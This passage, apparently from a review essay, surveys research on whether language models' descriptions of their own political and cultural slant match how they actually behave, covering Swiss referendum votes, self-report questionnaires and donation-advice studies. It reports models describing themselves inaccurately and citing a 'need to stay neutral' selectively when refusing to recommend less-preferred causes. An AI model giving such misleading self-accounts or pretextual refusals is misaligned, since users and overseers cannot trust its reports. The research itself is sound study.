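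The only evidence on cultural slant is a small pilot that a self-described beginner ran in a few days and posted on an online forum. Two Chinese models (Qwen 2.5 and Yi 1.5) and one French model (Mistral 7B) answered 30 questions about themselves, adapted from a psychological scale that separates an independent self-concept from an interdependent one, in which relationships define the person. The Chinese models leaned slightly towards interdependence (about −0.25 on the combined score) and Mistral slightly towards independence (0.21), but all three scored high on both. Yi's lean nearly vanished when the instructions were reworded. Because the pilot included only one European model, the difference could reflect the companies rather than the cultures. The pilot also did not measure how individualistic the models' advice was, so even a clear result would not have shown whether the self-descriptions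 were true.

### What the missing test would need

A self-placement and a measured position have to be on the same scale before anyone can compare them. One solution is to find people who answered a set of policy questions much as the model did, and look up where those people place themselves. Suppose, with invented figures, that they average 3.5 on the ten-point scale. The model places itself at 5. In the generic-agent control, it places "capable AI agents in general" at 4. What the question about itself adds is then

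gain = error of the generic reply − error of the self-placement = |4 − 3.5| − |5 − 3.5| = −1

The gain is negative, so researchers would have learned more about this model by asking it about AI in general.

Testing whether models know their own slant requires models with different slants. Almost all models land on the left of the Political Compass, so a model that had only read about this lean would usually place itself correctly. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) compared 66 models on Smartvote, a Swiss questionnaire that matches voters with candidates. On the main political dimension, the models differed from one another less than members of the same party did in four of the six parties. With so little variation, there is little for a model to know about its own slant beyond what is true of models in general.

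The country question may work better, because a model that repeats what people write about AI would probably say "American". That would be a poor answer for Claude Sonnet 4, whose survey answers came closest to Germany's.

The accuracy of a model's self-description also depends on the test used to check it. On Smartvote, the 66 models agreed most with the Social Democrats and the Greens. On proposals from actual Swiss referendums, they moved to the centre and agreed most with Die Mitte and the FDP, and two models voted no whichever side the proposal came from. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* suggests that models may endorse progressive principles but not progressive policies once costs and counterarguments are presented. If so, "I lean left" is right about the first test and wrong about the second, and a good self-description would have to include the difference.

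### Eight models choose between their own articles

In *Through the LLM Looking Glass*, Kennedy, Imani and colleagues (2025) had each model judge articles it had written, a method they call self-assessment. They chose eight small models with 7 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). The political material was 1,000 topics relevant to American elections, which GPT-4o proposed and people checked. The economic material was 1,048 real news headlines.

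For each political topic, a model wrote five articles: two at a user's request (one Democratic, one Republican), two in the role of a Democratic or Republican journalist, and one with no instruction about perspective. The economic articles followed the same plan, with socialist and capitalist in place of Democratic and Republican. The model then read two or three of its own articles on the same topic, in random order and without labels, and had to reply with the number of the one it preferred. The main results for politics, from the articles that a user had requested, were as follows.

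| Model | Picked the Democratic article out of two | Picked Democratic / Republican / neutral out of three |
|---|---|---|
| Command R7B (Cohere) | 52% | 35 / 33 / 32% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 8B version | 54% | 34 / 33 / 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54% | 49 / 17 / 34% |
| Ministral 8B (Mistral) | 59% | 50 / 22 / 28% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59% | 45 / 21 / 34% |
| Gemma 2 9B (Google) | 67% | 49 / 12 / 39% |
| GLM-4 9B | 74% | 48 / 15 / 37% |
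| Phi-4 14B (Microsoft) | 76% | 44 / 17 / 39% |

All eight models preferred the Democratic article, some only slightly. Kennedy and colleagues count Llama among the balanced models, which fits its choices between pairs of articles. But when a neutral article was also available, Llama picked the Democratic one almost three times as often as the Republican one.

The economic results are less clear than the paper suggests. It reports that models from China lean towards socialism, and when choosing between two articles, Qwen picked the socialist one 67% of the time and GLM 59%. But DeepSeek's model, also from a Chinese company though built on Llama, picked it only 48% of the time. With three articles to choose from, the French model Ministral picked the socialist one more often than Qwen (41% against 35%).

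None of this required a model to report its own slant. It gave a number a thousand times and the researchers counted the answers, so the result measures its behaviour. Phi-4 could pick the Democratic article in three out of four pairs and still describe itself as perfectly balanced when asked afterwards. The partisan articles were slanted on request, so they don't show what the model writes by default. Only the article written without instructions does, and nobody checked whether it was slanted.

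The method may not even measure preference, since a model might pick the Democratic article because it writes better Democratic articles. The paper has some evidence for this. The lean was generally smaller, and much smaller for GLM and Phi-4, when the articles came from a model playing a partisan journalist rather than one serving a user's request. The judge was the same in both cases, and only the articles had changed. Kennedy and colleagues leave the reasons for the models' choices to future research.

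They also asked the models which article was less biased, which comes closer to testing self-knowledge. Command R7B generally chose the same article it had preferred, and the paper counts this as integrity. The match could equally mean that the model doesn't notice slant in articles it likes. Qwen and Ministral, whose two answers differed more, may have been better at noticing when an article they preferred was one-sided.

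The trouble with letting the author be the judge can be put in one line:

judged slant = slant of the article − the judge's idea of the centre

Suppose the public would put the political centre at 0, and a model's ordinary articles sit two points to the left, at −2. If the model also places the centre at −2, it scores the articles at −2 − (−2) = 0 and reports no slant. Its judgement can be careful, honest and consistent and still miss any slant it shares with the articles. A cultural default is almost by definition shared in this way, so a model can detect one by reading its own output only if it has a standard from somewhere else.

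Outside labels provide such a standard. *Investigating Bias in LLM-Based Bias Detection* (2024) had GPT-3.5 rate news articles already labelled for slant, including 1,022 sets of a left, a centre and a right article about the same event. Labelling Kennedy's articles in this way would show whether a model misjudges its own text in particular or anyone's text.

*Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) ran a version of this test on social stereotypes. It first measured indirectly which traits models associated with groups such as men and women, then asked the models openly about the same groups and traits, making the purpose plain. According to *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models* (2025), that work found that stated and indirect bias often diverge, and that methods for reducing stated bias may not reduce indirect bias. Social stereotypes differ from political or cultural assumptions,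 but the result is a reason not to treat a model's report that it is unbiased as evidence that it has no bias.

### How post-training changes a self-portrait

A model's account of itself may not come from looking at its behaviour. Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, propose that post-training shapes that account in two ways. It adds an agreeable self-portrait, which they call persona installation. It also stops the model from making certain claims about itself, which they call attribution gating.

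The theory grew out of earlier work in which 50 models answered 45 psychological questionnaires. The models differed most in how far they presented themselves as having experiences at all, a dimension the researchers named after Pinocchio. A reanalysis split this dimension into two scales. Scale B covers claims about warmth, absorption, meaning and small pleasures ("Even little things can make me happy"), which developers tend to welcome in an assistant. Scale A covers claims about distress, loss of control, personal flaws and a wish for power, which developers tend to discourage.

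The final questionnaire has 24 statements per scale. A model rates each statement in a separate conversation, once as itself and once as a typical person. Plisiecki and colleagues reverse the ratings for statements worded in the opposite direction, rescale all ratings to run from 0 to 1, and average them. They wrote three forms of the questionnaire to make sure that the scales did not depend on particular sentences: the original statements, paraphrases, and new statements on the same themes. Across 41 models, scores on the same scale correlated at 0.84 between forms, while scores on different scales correlated at 0.27. Scores on the original statements correlated at 0.93 with those from eight months earlier.

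A single statement was much less reliable, with an average correlation of 0.56 over the eight months. One question about left and right, asked once, would probably be about as unreliable, so a self-placement test should use many questions.

The main experiment covered 206 models with publicly available weights, of which 183 gave enough usable answers. It included 67 pairs, each consisting of the same model before and after post-training. Scale B rose in 62 of the 67 pairs, by 0.20 on average, and the average rose for all 11 organizations that built the models. This is strong evidence for persona installation, but the two versions were tested in different formats. Models without post-training cannot hold a chat, so the researchers forced them to reply with a number on the scale, while the post-trained models answered in their usual chat format. The 0.20 therefore includes any effect of the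 difference in format.

The evidence for gating is more mixed. Scores on scale A rose by an average of 0.04 after post-training rather than falling, though individual models rose by as much as 0.41 or fell by as much as 0.39. Plisiecki and colleagues found that larger models scored lower on A among finished assistants (*r* = −0.42), while size made almost no difference among models without post-training (*r* = 0.11). In the clearest case, a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters fell from 0.47 to 0.08 after post-training. The researchers had not predicted the link with size and say it needs confirming on new models. Most of the 23 models without a score had refused too often, so the most heavily gated ones may be missing.

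The comparison between "yourself" and "a typical person" is more persuasive. In the earlier set of 41 models, the quarter with the lowest A scores agreed with statements of distress at 0.19 when answering for themselves and 0.47 when answering for a typical person. The figures for the highest quarter were 0.54 and 0.58. The low scorers can evidently agree with such statements, and their agreement drops only when they answer for themselves. Models without post-training also showed a small gap of this kind (0.09), so post-training strengthens an existing tendency.

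Plisiecki and colleagues conclude that self-reports mainly reveal policies that training has shaped. They did not inspect the training data, so "installation" and "gating" are interpretations of scores. But in the OLMo family of models, whose intermediate versions are public, most of the change on scale A came when the model learned to imitate written example answers. The later stages, which reward better answers, only refined it. That fits the idea that the model learned to describe itself from those examples.

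### Would a model admit to a slant?

None of the twelve themes in the questionnaire is political or cultural, so applying the theory to slant takes some guesswork. The agreeable half of the theory seems easy to apply, because people like to hear an assistant say things like "I respect all cultures and try to be balanced," and a model could learn to say this whether or not its advice is balanced.

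The effect of training on admissions of bias is harder to predict. Admitting flaws is one of the themes on scale A, which suggests that some models would deny a Western slant in themselves but readily acknowledge one in AI in general. Yet "my training data may give me a Western bias" also sounds modest and responsible, so training could just as well reward saying it. A model would then say it even if its developer had removed the slant. Both outcomes fit the theory, and in both the reply depends on what sounds acceptable.

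This complicates the generic-agent control. A model may describe itself differently from AI agents in general because it has accurate information about itself, or because it avoids saying about itself what it readily says about others. Distinguishing the two requires checking whether its self-description matches its measured behaviour more closely than its description of agents in general does.

There is also reason to expect a model's description of its slant to diverge from its actual slant. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) found that OLMo 3 favoured a larger welfare state, environmental protection and a liberal society at every stage of training, and only the strength of these stances varied. If a model leans this way before it is trained as an assistant, that training can greatly change how it describes itself without changing the direction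 of its lean. The signal in the earliest versions was weak, though, partly because such models follow prompts poorly.

### Developers' instructions about views

Developers write documents about how a model should present itself, and these probably influence what it says about itself. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's "formal framework for model behavior". OpenAI summarized the relevant part of the February 2025 version as an instruction to be objective by default and not to steer users with an agenda. A model that has learned this will naturally say it aims to be objective when someone asks about its politics, but that reply describes its instructions rather than how it actually answers.

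OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) uses "default" to mean a behaviour that users or developers can override, unlike the fixed rules. OpenAI chose these defaults and wrote them down, and it concedes that they "will not work for all users and contexts". But a cultural default, such as starting the care-home question from the mother's independence, can exist without anyone having chosen it, and a model can't look it up in the document.

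OpenAI keeps revising the text. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list a new section in August 2026, "Be clear about capabilities and limits", and a cultural slant could reasonably count as a limit. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* list another revision in October 2026, which included clearer guidance on five core values. A model trained on an earlier version may therefore repeat instructions that no longer apply.

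The accuracy of such a recital depends on how well models follow their documents. *SpecEval* (2025) checked 16 models against their developers' written principles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% on Anthropic's constitution for Claude. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 79%, with lower scores for avoiding political manipulation, although OpenAI's models did relatively well at presenting varied political opinions. These models are all old now, but on these figures, a model that described itself by quoting its principles would have been wrong fairly often, including on politics, where a reader could not have predicted the errors from the principles.

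A different kind of document might help. In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) argue that a constitution should show who wrote it and for whom, because hiding this only makes its partiality harder to find. They also want it to mark disputed provisions and print the minority's wording next to the majority's. A model trained on such a text could at least repeat an accurate account of whose assumptions it started from. Their experiments simulate the drafting process with good and bad participants but don't train a model, so it is unknown whether a model would repeat that account at the right moment.

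### Declining to answer, claiming neutrality and being neutral

When a user asks a chatbot which party has the better plan for health insurance, it might reply that it does not take sides, describe itself as politically neutral, or set out the plans in a way that supporters of both parties find fair. People tend to treat these as the same thing, but a model can do any one of them without the other two.

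A model that declines to answer is following a rule about what to say, and that rule can be superficial. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested seven chatbots with political quizzes and found that most had guardrails against taking positions. The testers could easily get around these guardrails, except in Google's Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4. Even so, Claude Sonnet 4 declined many of Pourdavood's survey questions only when it had no system prompt.

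Part of OpenAI's published test of political bias measures whether ChatGPT refrains from acting as if it had political opinions of its own and from amplifying a user's emotional political language. Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, points out that the company never defines bias. Both kinds of restraint are worth measuring, but a model could do well on both and still advise every parent and daughter discussing a care home from the same cultural starting point, because such advice contains no political opinion to suppress.

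A claim of neutrality can be false. In PsyPost's *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, Tijl De Bie of Ghent University says that companies have answered worries about influence by claiming their models are somehow neutral. He objects that people from different cultures will disagree about what neutral means on a given issue. A model that repeats its developer's claim has the same problem, and it may fail to identify whose idea of neutral it is using.

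Finding out whether a model is neutral requires asking people. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) treats an answer as neutral to the extent that people on both sides of an issue approve of it. The models' ordinary answers leaned liberal. GPT's leaned the most, with approval scores of 0.72 on the liberal side and 0.60 on the conservative side. The lean varied widely by issue, and the two sides of an issue don't always match liberal and conservative. The method could be extended to cultures by asking readers in Seoul and Copenhagen whether they approve of the same answer about care homes.

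Because a model's slant varies between issues, any self-placement on a single scale is a problem. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that a moderate average can conceal strongly partisan positions that cancel out. A model that is far left on half the issues and far right on the rest would be correct, on average, to call itself a centrist, but a user who relied on that would be misled about every issue.

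## Comparing what models say with what they do

A user who relies on a model's account of its values wants to know how the model will behave. Researchers have tested whether such accounts predict behaviour by comparing the same model's stated values with what it does. Their results conflict, partly because some studies collected survey answers and others collected self-descriptions, which, unlike survey answers, can be right or wrong about the model.

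### Values and actions in twelve countries

Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, compared what models say with what they do across cultures. They paired 12 countries, including the United States, Germany, Nigeria and the Philippines, with 11 topics such as health, work and religion. They also took 56 values from a list by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, among them "honest", "obedient" and "choosing own goals". For each value in each of the 132 country-topic pairs, a language model wrote one action that expresses the value and one that goes against it, 14,784 in all.

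Shen and colleagues gave seven models two tasks. In the first, they asked the model how strongly it agreed with a value, and in the second, they asked it to choose between the two actions. They used eight wordings for each task and averaged the answers.

One of their examples concerns work in India. The prompt told the model to suppose that it was from India and asked what it thought, in the context of work, of "social power", which the list defines as control over others. The model disagreed with this value. In the second task it picked the action of someone who makes decisions for a team, delegates tasks and holds everyone to deadlines. On a scale from 0 (agree) to 1 (disagree), suppose that the stated value averaged 0.8 and the chosen action 0.1 (these two figures are invented). The distance is then

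|stated value − chosen action| = |0.8 − 0.1| = 0.7

which is large. It is doubtful whether the model contradicted itself, though. Someone can dislike dominance and still think that a team leader should set deadlines.

Shen and colleagues used these distances to rank the 56 values in each country. Their main measure, however, is an alignment rate, which is harder to read than it looks:

alignment rate = 2*B* / (2*B* + *M*)

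Here *B* is the number of cases in which the model rejects the value in both tasks, and *M* is the number of mismatches. Cases in which the model accepts the value both times, which are the large majority, don't count. If a model accepts the value twice in 80 of 100 cases, rejects it twice in 5 and gives mismatched answers in 15, its answers match 85% of the time, but its alignment rate is 10 / (10 + 15) = 0.4.

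The real results look much like this. GPT-3.5's average rate was far lower than GPT-4o-mini's (0.18 versus 0.56), but the share of answers that failed to match was similar, at 19% and 15%. GPT-4o had the fewest mismatches (14%), yet it scored lower than GPT-4o-mini. The raw percentages also mislead, because they make the models look more consistent than they are. Almost anyone will endorse honesty or health twice in a row.

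Models also differ in the direction of their mismatches. In 1,385 of its 1,421 mismatches, GPT-3.5 rejected a value and then chose the action that expresses it. Claude Sonnet 4 mostly did the reverse, endorsing the value but choosing the action against it in 903 of its 1,106 mismatches. So a reader can't correct for the gap between stated values and actions by assuming that models always overstate their values.

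The gap between models' statements and actions was widest for countries in Africa and Asia. GPT-4o-mini's alignment rate was 0.67 for the United States but 0.47 for the Philippines, and Llama 3.3's was 0.52 for France but 0.30 for Uganda. Four of the seven models had their lowest rate for the Philippines. For that country, GPT-4o-mini's statements and actions differed most on "choosing own goals", a value on which they nearly agreed for the United States.

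This pattern could mean that models have a less coherent picture of life outside the West. It could also mean that the actions for those countries reflected the values less accurately. When people from nine of the countries checked ten actions each, the Americans and Germans judged that all ten reflected the value correctly, while the Egyptians said this of only seven. Nobody from Nigeria, Pakistan or Uganda took part in the check.

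In both tasks, the model answers survey questions while playing a role. Neither task measures the model's own values or how it acts when the prompt doesn't mention a country. The study shows that most of these models play an American more consistently than a Filipino. This is weak evidence of a cultural default, and it doesn't show whether a model can recognize that it has one.

### A questionnaire and 48 referendums

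The most thorough political comparison comes from Switzerland, where citizens vote on national proposals four times a year. As described earlier, *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, by the independent researcher Joel Barmettler, found that models agreed with left-wing parties on the Smartvote questionnaire but with centrist parties on real referendums.

Smartvote has 75 policy questions, such as whether Switzerland should introduce a minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. Barmettler left out eight that ask people to divide up a budget. Respondents choose between "no" (0), "rather no" (25), "rather yes" (75) and "yes" (100), and 184 members of the Swiss parliament had answered the same questions before the 2023 election. He measured how far a model agreed with a party as

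agreement = 100 × (1 − average of (model's answer − party's answer)² / 100²)

If a model answers "rather yes" and the party answers "rather no", they differ by 50 points, and their agreement on that question is 100 × (1 − 0.25) = 75.

All 66 models fell left of parliament's centre, and neither a model's country of origin nor whether its weights were public made a detectable difference.

For the second test, Barmettler collected 48 national votes held between March 2021 and March 2026. He gave nine leading models the short summary from the official voters' booklet, in German, and told them to answer yes or no. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the time, which left eight. He compared their votes with the recommendations of the six main parties.

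He ordered the parties from left to right and correlated this order with each model's agreement with them, so a negative correlation means more agreement with the left. The average correlation was −0.77 on the questionnaire and +0.34 on the referendums. The models agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with the centrist party Die Mitte on the questionnaire, but 22 points less on the referendums. Only Claude Opus 4.6 was closest to the same party, the Green Liberals, on both.

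The models that leaned furthest left on the questionnaire also did not vote furthest left. The rank correlation between the two positions was −0.25 (*p* = 0.55), which is no evidence of a link in either direction, but not good evidence against one either. With eight models, a rank correlation has to reach roughly 0.7 to be distinguishable from chance, and the models' questionnaire positions were close together, which makes a link harder to detect. The shift towards the centre is much better supported, because it appeared in all eight models.

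### Poor self-report or two different measurements?

Both tests in this study collect survey answers, one about policies in general and one about particular bills. The models leaned progressive on the first but voted like centrists on the second. The models did not describe their own politics in either test, so the study doesn't show how they would have described themselves.

Barmettler prefers the explanation already mentioned, the step from principles to concrete bills. Left-wing parties recommend change more often, so a model that rejects more proposals once it sees the details will match their recommendations less often without becoming more right-wing. The two models that mostly voted no whichever side a proposal came from fit this explanation well. Grok 4.20 voted yes on only 3 of the 48 proposals and Mistral Large on 8.

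The explanation fits the other models less well, since they voted yes about half the time. The contrast between principle and policy is also less sharp than the paper's title suggests, because a minimum wage of 4,000 francs is quite concrete. Exposure to counterarguments cannot be the reason either, because the questionnaire prompts included arguments for and against, while the short referendum summaries included none.

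The change of scale was bound to reduce agreement with every party, because a mild disagreement lowers the score by 25 points on the questionnaire but by 100 in a yes-or-no vote. It doesn't explain why agreement fell by 37 points for the Social Democrats and only 6 for the centre-right FDP. If anything, the questionnaire's formula favours parties with moderate answers, which works against Barmettler's finding.

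A more serious problem is that a model may have memorized the results, which could explain why GPT-5.4 voted with the Swiss majority in 47 of 48 referendums. Centrist parties are usually on the winning side in Switzerland, so a model that recalls the outcomes will look centrist, although Barmettler argues that remembering who won does not determine which party a model agrees with. He found no significant drop in agreement with the majority on votes held after a model's release. That check relies mainly on Llama 4 Maverick and Command A, with eight later votes each, and provides little evidence about GPT-5.4.

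Other comparisons of principles with choices have a similar difficulty. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked models general questions, such as whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes about jobs. They then gave them concrete tasks, such as choosing "she" or "he" for a nurse. Across 23 such principles, the probability that a model followed a principle in a task differed from the probability that it endorsed the principle by an average of 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

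The nurse example is a fair test of the stated principle. In another pair, however, the general question is whether people care more about looks than money when they choose a partner, while in the concrete one the model plays Peter, a man who must pick between two women. The model could take a cynical view of other people and still make a generous choice as Peter without contradicting itself. These are also survey answers, since a model can sincerely believe that models should avoid stereotypes without claiming that it avoids them itself.

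In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) add that most such studies force a choice between two options, which mixes the model's real preferences with the effects of the format. Shen and colleagues' two-action task and a yes-or-no referendum both have this weakness.

### A questionnaire written for language models

When studies find a gap between how models describe themselves and how they behave, the choice of questions may explain it. Most of these studies used personality tests designed for humans, especially the Big Five, which measures traits such as extraversion and neuroticism. A language model could give meaningless answers about whether it is the life of the party and still report accurately how often it refuses requests.

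For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about things chatbots do, such as adding unrequested background or giving in when a user objects. Most were statements like "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for". Contreras asked the models how well each statement described their "typical behavior", so the answers are self-descriptions. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times, each time in a new conversation.

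The answers were very consistent, and the questionnaire was reliable by the usual standards of psychological testing. The answers fell into five groups, and the same groups appeared when Contreras split the data in half or left out one developer at a time.

To measure behaviour, the study had every model reply five times to each of 20 ordinary user messages, such as a request for restaurant tips. Of the 2,500 replies, 151 people rated a sample of 300. Three AI models also rated the replies, but never those from their own developer. The correlations below show whether models that describe themselves as more cautious, for example, also seem more cautious to other raters.

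| Trait | What a high score means | Self-description and human ratings | Human and AI ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Adapts to the user and engages | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Deference | Stays within the request, withholds judgement | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | Cautious, refuses ambiguous requests | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | Original and opinionated | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | Adds disclaimers, preambles and offers | 0.40 | 0.53 |
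| Average | | 0.09 | 0.51 |

People and AI raters agreed fairly well about how the models behaved, so there was a consistent pattern for the models to describe. But the models' self-descriptions were almost unrelated to their rated behavior (average *r* = 0.09, 95% CI −0.07 to 0.18). Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Llama 4 Maverick placed itself near the average, but people rated it among the most guarded.

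Verbosity is a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40 between self-descriptions and human ratings. The ratings had a reliability of 0.31, so even a perfect self-description would correlate with them at only about √0.31 = 0.56, and the observed correlation is 71% of that. The confidence interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70, so the exception may not hold up. Self-described verbosity hardly correlated with the number of words in the replies (0.12), so the ease of counting length doesn't seem to explain the exception.

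The result rules out the explanation that human questionnaires are to blame for the whole gap, but it leaves others open. There were only twenty messages, four for each trait. The instructions also said that there were no correct or incorrect answers, which is normal in a personality test but odd in a test of accuracy. The models' answers also depended on the format. When Contreras described situations and asked the models what they would do, their ranking barely correlated with the one from the direct statements (*r* = −0.07).

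Testing cultural self-descriptions with AI raters alone could also be misleading, since an AI rater may share the model's assumptions. In Contreras's study, models' self-descriptions of their responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with AI ratings but only 0.18 with human ratings. Had he used only AI raters, he would have concluded that models describe their own responsiveness accurately.

### Describing one's own advice

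A Google study, *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to the care-home case because it asks models about the advice they give. The researchers took statements from psychological questionnaires on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness, and rewrote each as a claim about advice, such as "I recommend that a person should be future oriented". A model rates each claim from 1 to 7, and this rating is its self-description.

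Gemini 3 then turned 155 of these claims into dilemmas. In one, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland and hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. Three people checked every dilemma, and ten others chose the action they preferred. For each of the 2,262 dilemmas that remained, 25 models gave 20 short replies in their own words, and another model recorded which action each reply recommended.

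To compare self-ratings with advice, Taubenfeld and colleagues used only dilemmas on which fewer than 70% of people agreed. This was sensible because a model that generally recommends seeing the other person's side can still rate itself accurately if it makes an exception for someone who is obviously behaving badly.

All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the midpoint of the self-rating scale doesn't correspond to recommending the impulsive action half the time. The dilemmas deliberately make both options attractive, so someone who is cautious by most people's standards might still choose the impulsive one in 55% of them. The prompt also forbade models to recommend both options or neither, which they otherwise often did, and the caution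 they reported may show up mainly as this kind of hedging.

The comparisons of rank are harder to dismiss. Models that rated themselves higher on a trait did not reliably show more of it in their advice. Within a single model, the claims it rated highest did not reliably match the advice it gave most, and for several traits the relation was negative. Even when people split evenly, a model recommended the same action in more than 90% of its replies on average. The models therefore described their own behaviour badly even though it was consistent.

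One dilemma also shows how easily a cultural label can be wrong. A manager who is as frightened of layoffs as the rest of the team asks whether to admit it. Claude Sonnet 4 recommended admitting the fear, because openness builds trust. The people who judged the dilemmas were mostly American and British, and 90% preferred that the manager hide the fear. If Claude had called its advice typically American or Western, it would have repeated a stereotype.

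### When self-reports do predict behaviour

In other conditions, models' self-reports predict their behaviour about as well as people's self-reports predict theirs. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) point out that broad traits predict specific actions poorly in humans too, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. A person's stated intention to do a particular thing predicts it much better, with a correlation of about 0.47. Psychologists measure these intentions with questionnaires from the theory of planned behaviour, which name the exact action and situation.

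Kocielnik and colleagues wrote such questionnaires for four tasks. Models played a card game that measures risk-taking, answered questions under social pressure to agree (a test of sycophancy), gave and revised their confidence in their own answers (which the researchers call honesty), and sorted words in a test of implicit bias. One item for the card game reads "I intend to flip cards carefully". The items are self-descriptions of intentions rather than past behaviour.

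Each of the 11 models did each task under 54 conditions, which varied the randomness setting and the system prompt. The correlations show whether a model acted on an intention more in the conditions where it reported a stronger one. Contreras instead asked whether a model's self-description sets it apart from other models.

The study ran everything twice, once with the questionnaire and the task in the same conversation, so the model could see its earlier answers, and once with them in separate conversations.

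| Task | Intention or attitude and behaviour, same conversation | The same, separate conversations | Stability of the behaviour between the two versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

Within one conversation, the first three tasks averaged 0.40, close to the human figure. Even then, only 1 of 88 correlations for the Big Five was both significant and in the expected direction.

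Kocielnik and colleagues distinguish two reasons why what a model says might match what it does. One is a common cause, in which training has shaped both. The other is priming, in which the questionnaire changes the behaviour. For example, a model that has just answered questions about standing firm under pressure may stand firm because those questions are still in its context.

Asking for the self-report and testing the behaviour in separate conversations helps distinguish priming from a common cause, because priming cannot carry over from one conversation to another. For sycophancy, the link between report and behaviour disappeared when the conversations were separated. The models' reports stayed fairly similar whether the conversations were shared or separate, but their behaviour changed, which points to priming. The link for honesty mostly survived, so a common cause is more likely there,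 though Kocielnik and colleagues call this provisional. Gu and colleagues had already warned that models try to stay consistent with their earlier answers in a shared chat.

The strangest result is for implicit bias, where the correlation held after separation but was negative. The more strongly a model reported that it intended to sort words without bias, the more stereotyped its sorting was. A researcher can use such a report by reversing it, but it is no use to a user who takes it at face value, and a model that gives it does not have self-knowledge in any ordinary sense.

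The positive findings also depend heavily on the model. With all tasks pooled, only Claude 4.5 Haiku (0.65) and Llama 3.3 70B (0.66) kept a clearly positive link across separate conversations. Qwen 235B's link fell from 0.72 to −0.14. These findings are more consistent with Contreras's than they first appear, because he always used separate conversations and found almost no link.

Giving the models characters to play made their self-reports steadier from one conversation to the next, but it did not create a link between those reports and behaviour in any of the nine models that lacked one. This is a reason to be cautious about asking a model to answer as a Nigerian or an Indian, as Shen and colleagues did, and expecting its actions to match its answers.

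None of the four tasks concerns culture, so we can only guess how a cultural default would behave. Claude Sonnet 4's advice hardly changed when the user named a country. This seems closer to the stable behaviours here, so the model's description of that default might still be accurate in a new conversation. A political lean that reverses when the user turns out to be conservative looks more like sycophancy, so a model's description of that lean in one conversation may be a poor predictor of its behaviour in the next.

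### Preferences that carry over into advice

The strongest positive result comes from the UK AI Security Institute. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked five unnamed leading models to choose between pairs of entities that a user might donate to. The models compared all 2,556 possible pairs of 72 entities five times. In separate queries, a user asked which of two entities to give money to. The two sets of answers produced nearly identical rankings, with correlations from 0.94 to 0.98. When the user wanted to divide $100,000 among 36 of the entities, the correlations were still between 0.80 and 0.91.

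Priming cannot explain this, because the models never saw their earlier answers. Much of the result arises because "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" are nearly the same question. The models stated their preferences in survey answers about the entities and did not have to describe how they give advice. Still, the result shows that a preference stated in one conversation can shape advice in another without any instruction to act on it.

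The most likely reason the models in Google's study described their advice so poorly is that Taubenfeld and colleagues asked them about a general rule, then looked at situations full of details that might override it. Slama and colleagues asked about the specific issues that the advice would concern. A model that calls its advice "individualistic" is also describing it with a general rule. Its opinion on whether daughters should take in their ageing mothers would probably be a better guide to what it tells a daughter.

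Models' stated preferences affect their behavior less when the task is further removed from those preferences. Slama and colleagues also told the models that correct answers to reading questions would earn money for one of the entities. Two models scored less than one percentage point higher when the money went to entities they preferred, one scored slightly lower, and two showed no effect. The researchers found no effect on longer tasks with web search and programming tools, but they tested too few cases to detect a small one.

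Other studies have reported similar findings. When *Do LLMs Have Desires?* asked models to compare groups of people, they consistently valued people from sub-Saharan Africa above Western Europeans, and Muslims and atheists above Christians. It then tested whether such preferences work as incentives in a competition. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted seven models' rankings of religions, countries and policies. The rankings predicted further choices of the same kind with 94% accuracy, but the paper reports a gap between the rankings and the models' behaviour. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), preferences fitted to models' answers also failed to predict their choices in the final round of economic games, most consistently for how much money they kept for themselves.

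Another result from the donation study, which Slama and colleagues treat as exploratory, also bears directly on self-knowledge. Without special prompting, the models often refused to recommend an entity, and they refused more often for entities they preferred less. Three of the models cited a need to stay neutral in 27% to 30% of refusals for their least preferred entities, but in only 1% to 2% for their most preferred, where they nearly always called the donation a personal decision. A user who reads that the model must stay neutral has no way of knowing that it gives this reason more often for some causes than for others.

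## The same question in different languages

A daughter who asks in Arabic about her mother's falls may get different advice than she would in English. A model's description of its advice may then be accurate only for people who write to it in English. In Barmettler's study, models' consistency across Switzerland's languages ranged from 50% to 98%.

### How a language can change the question

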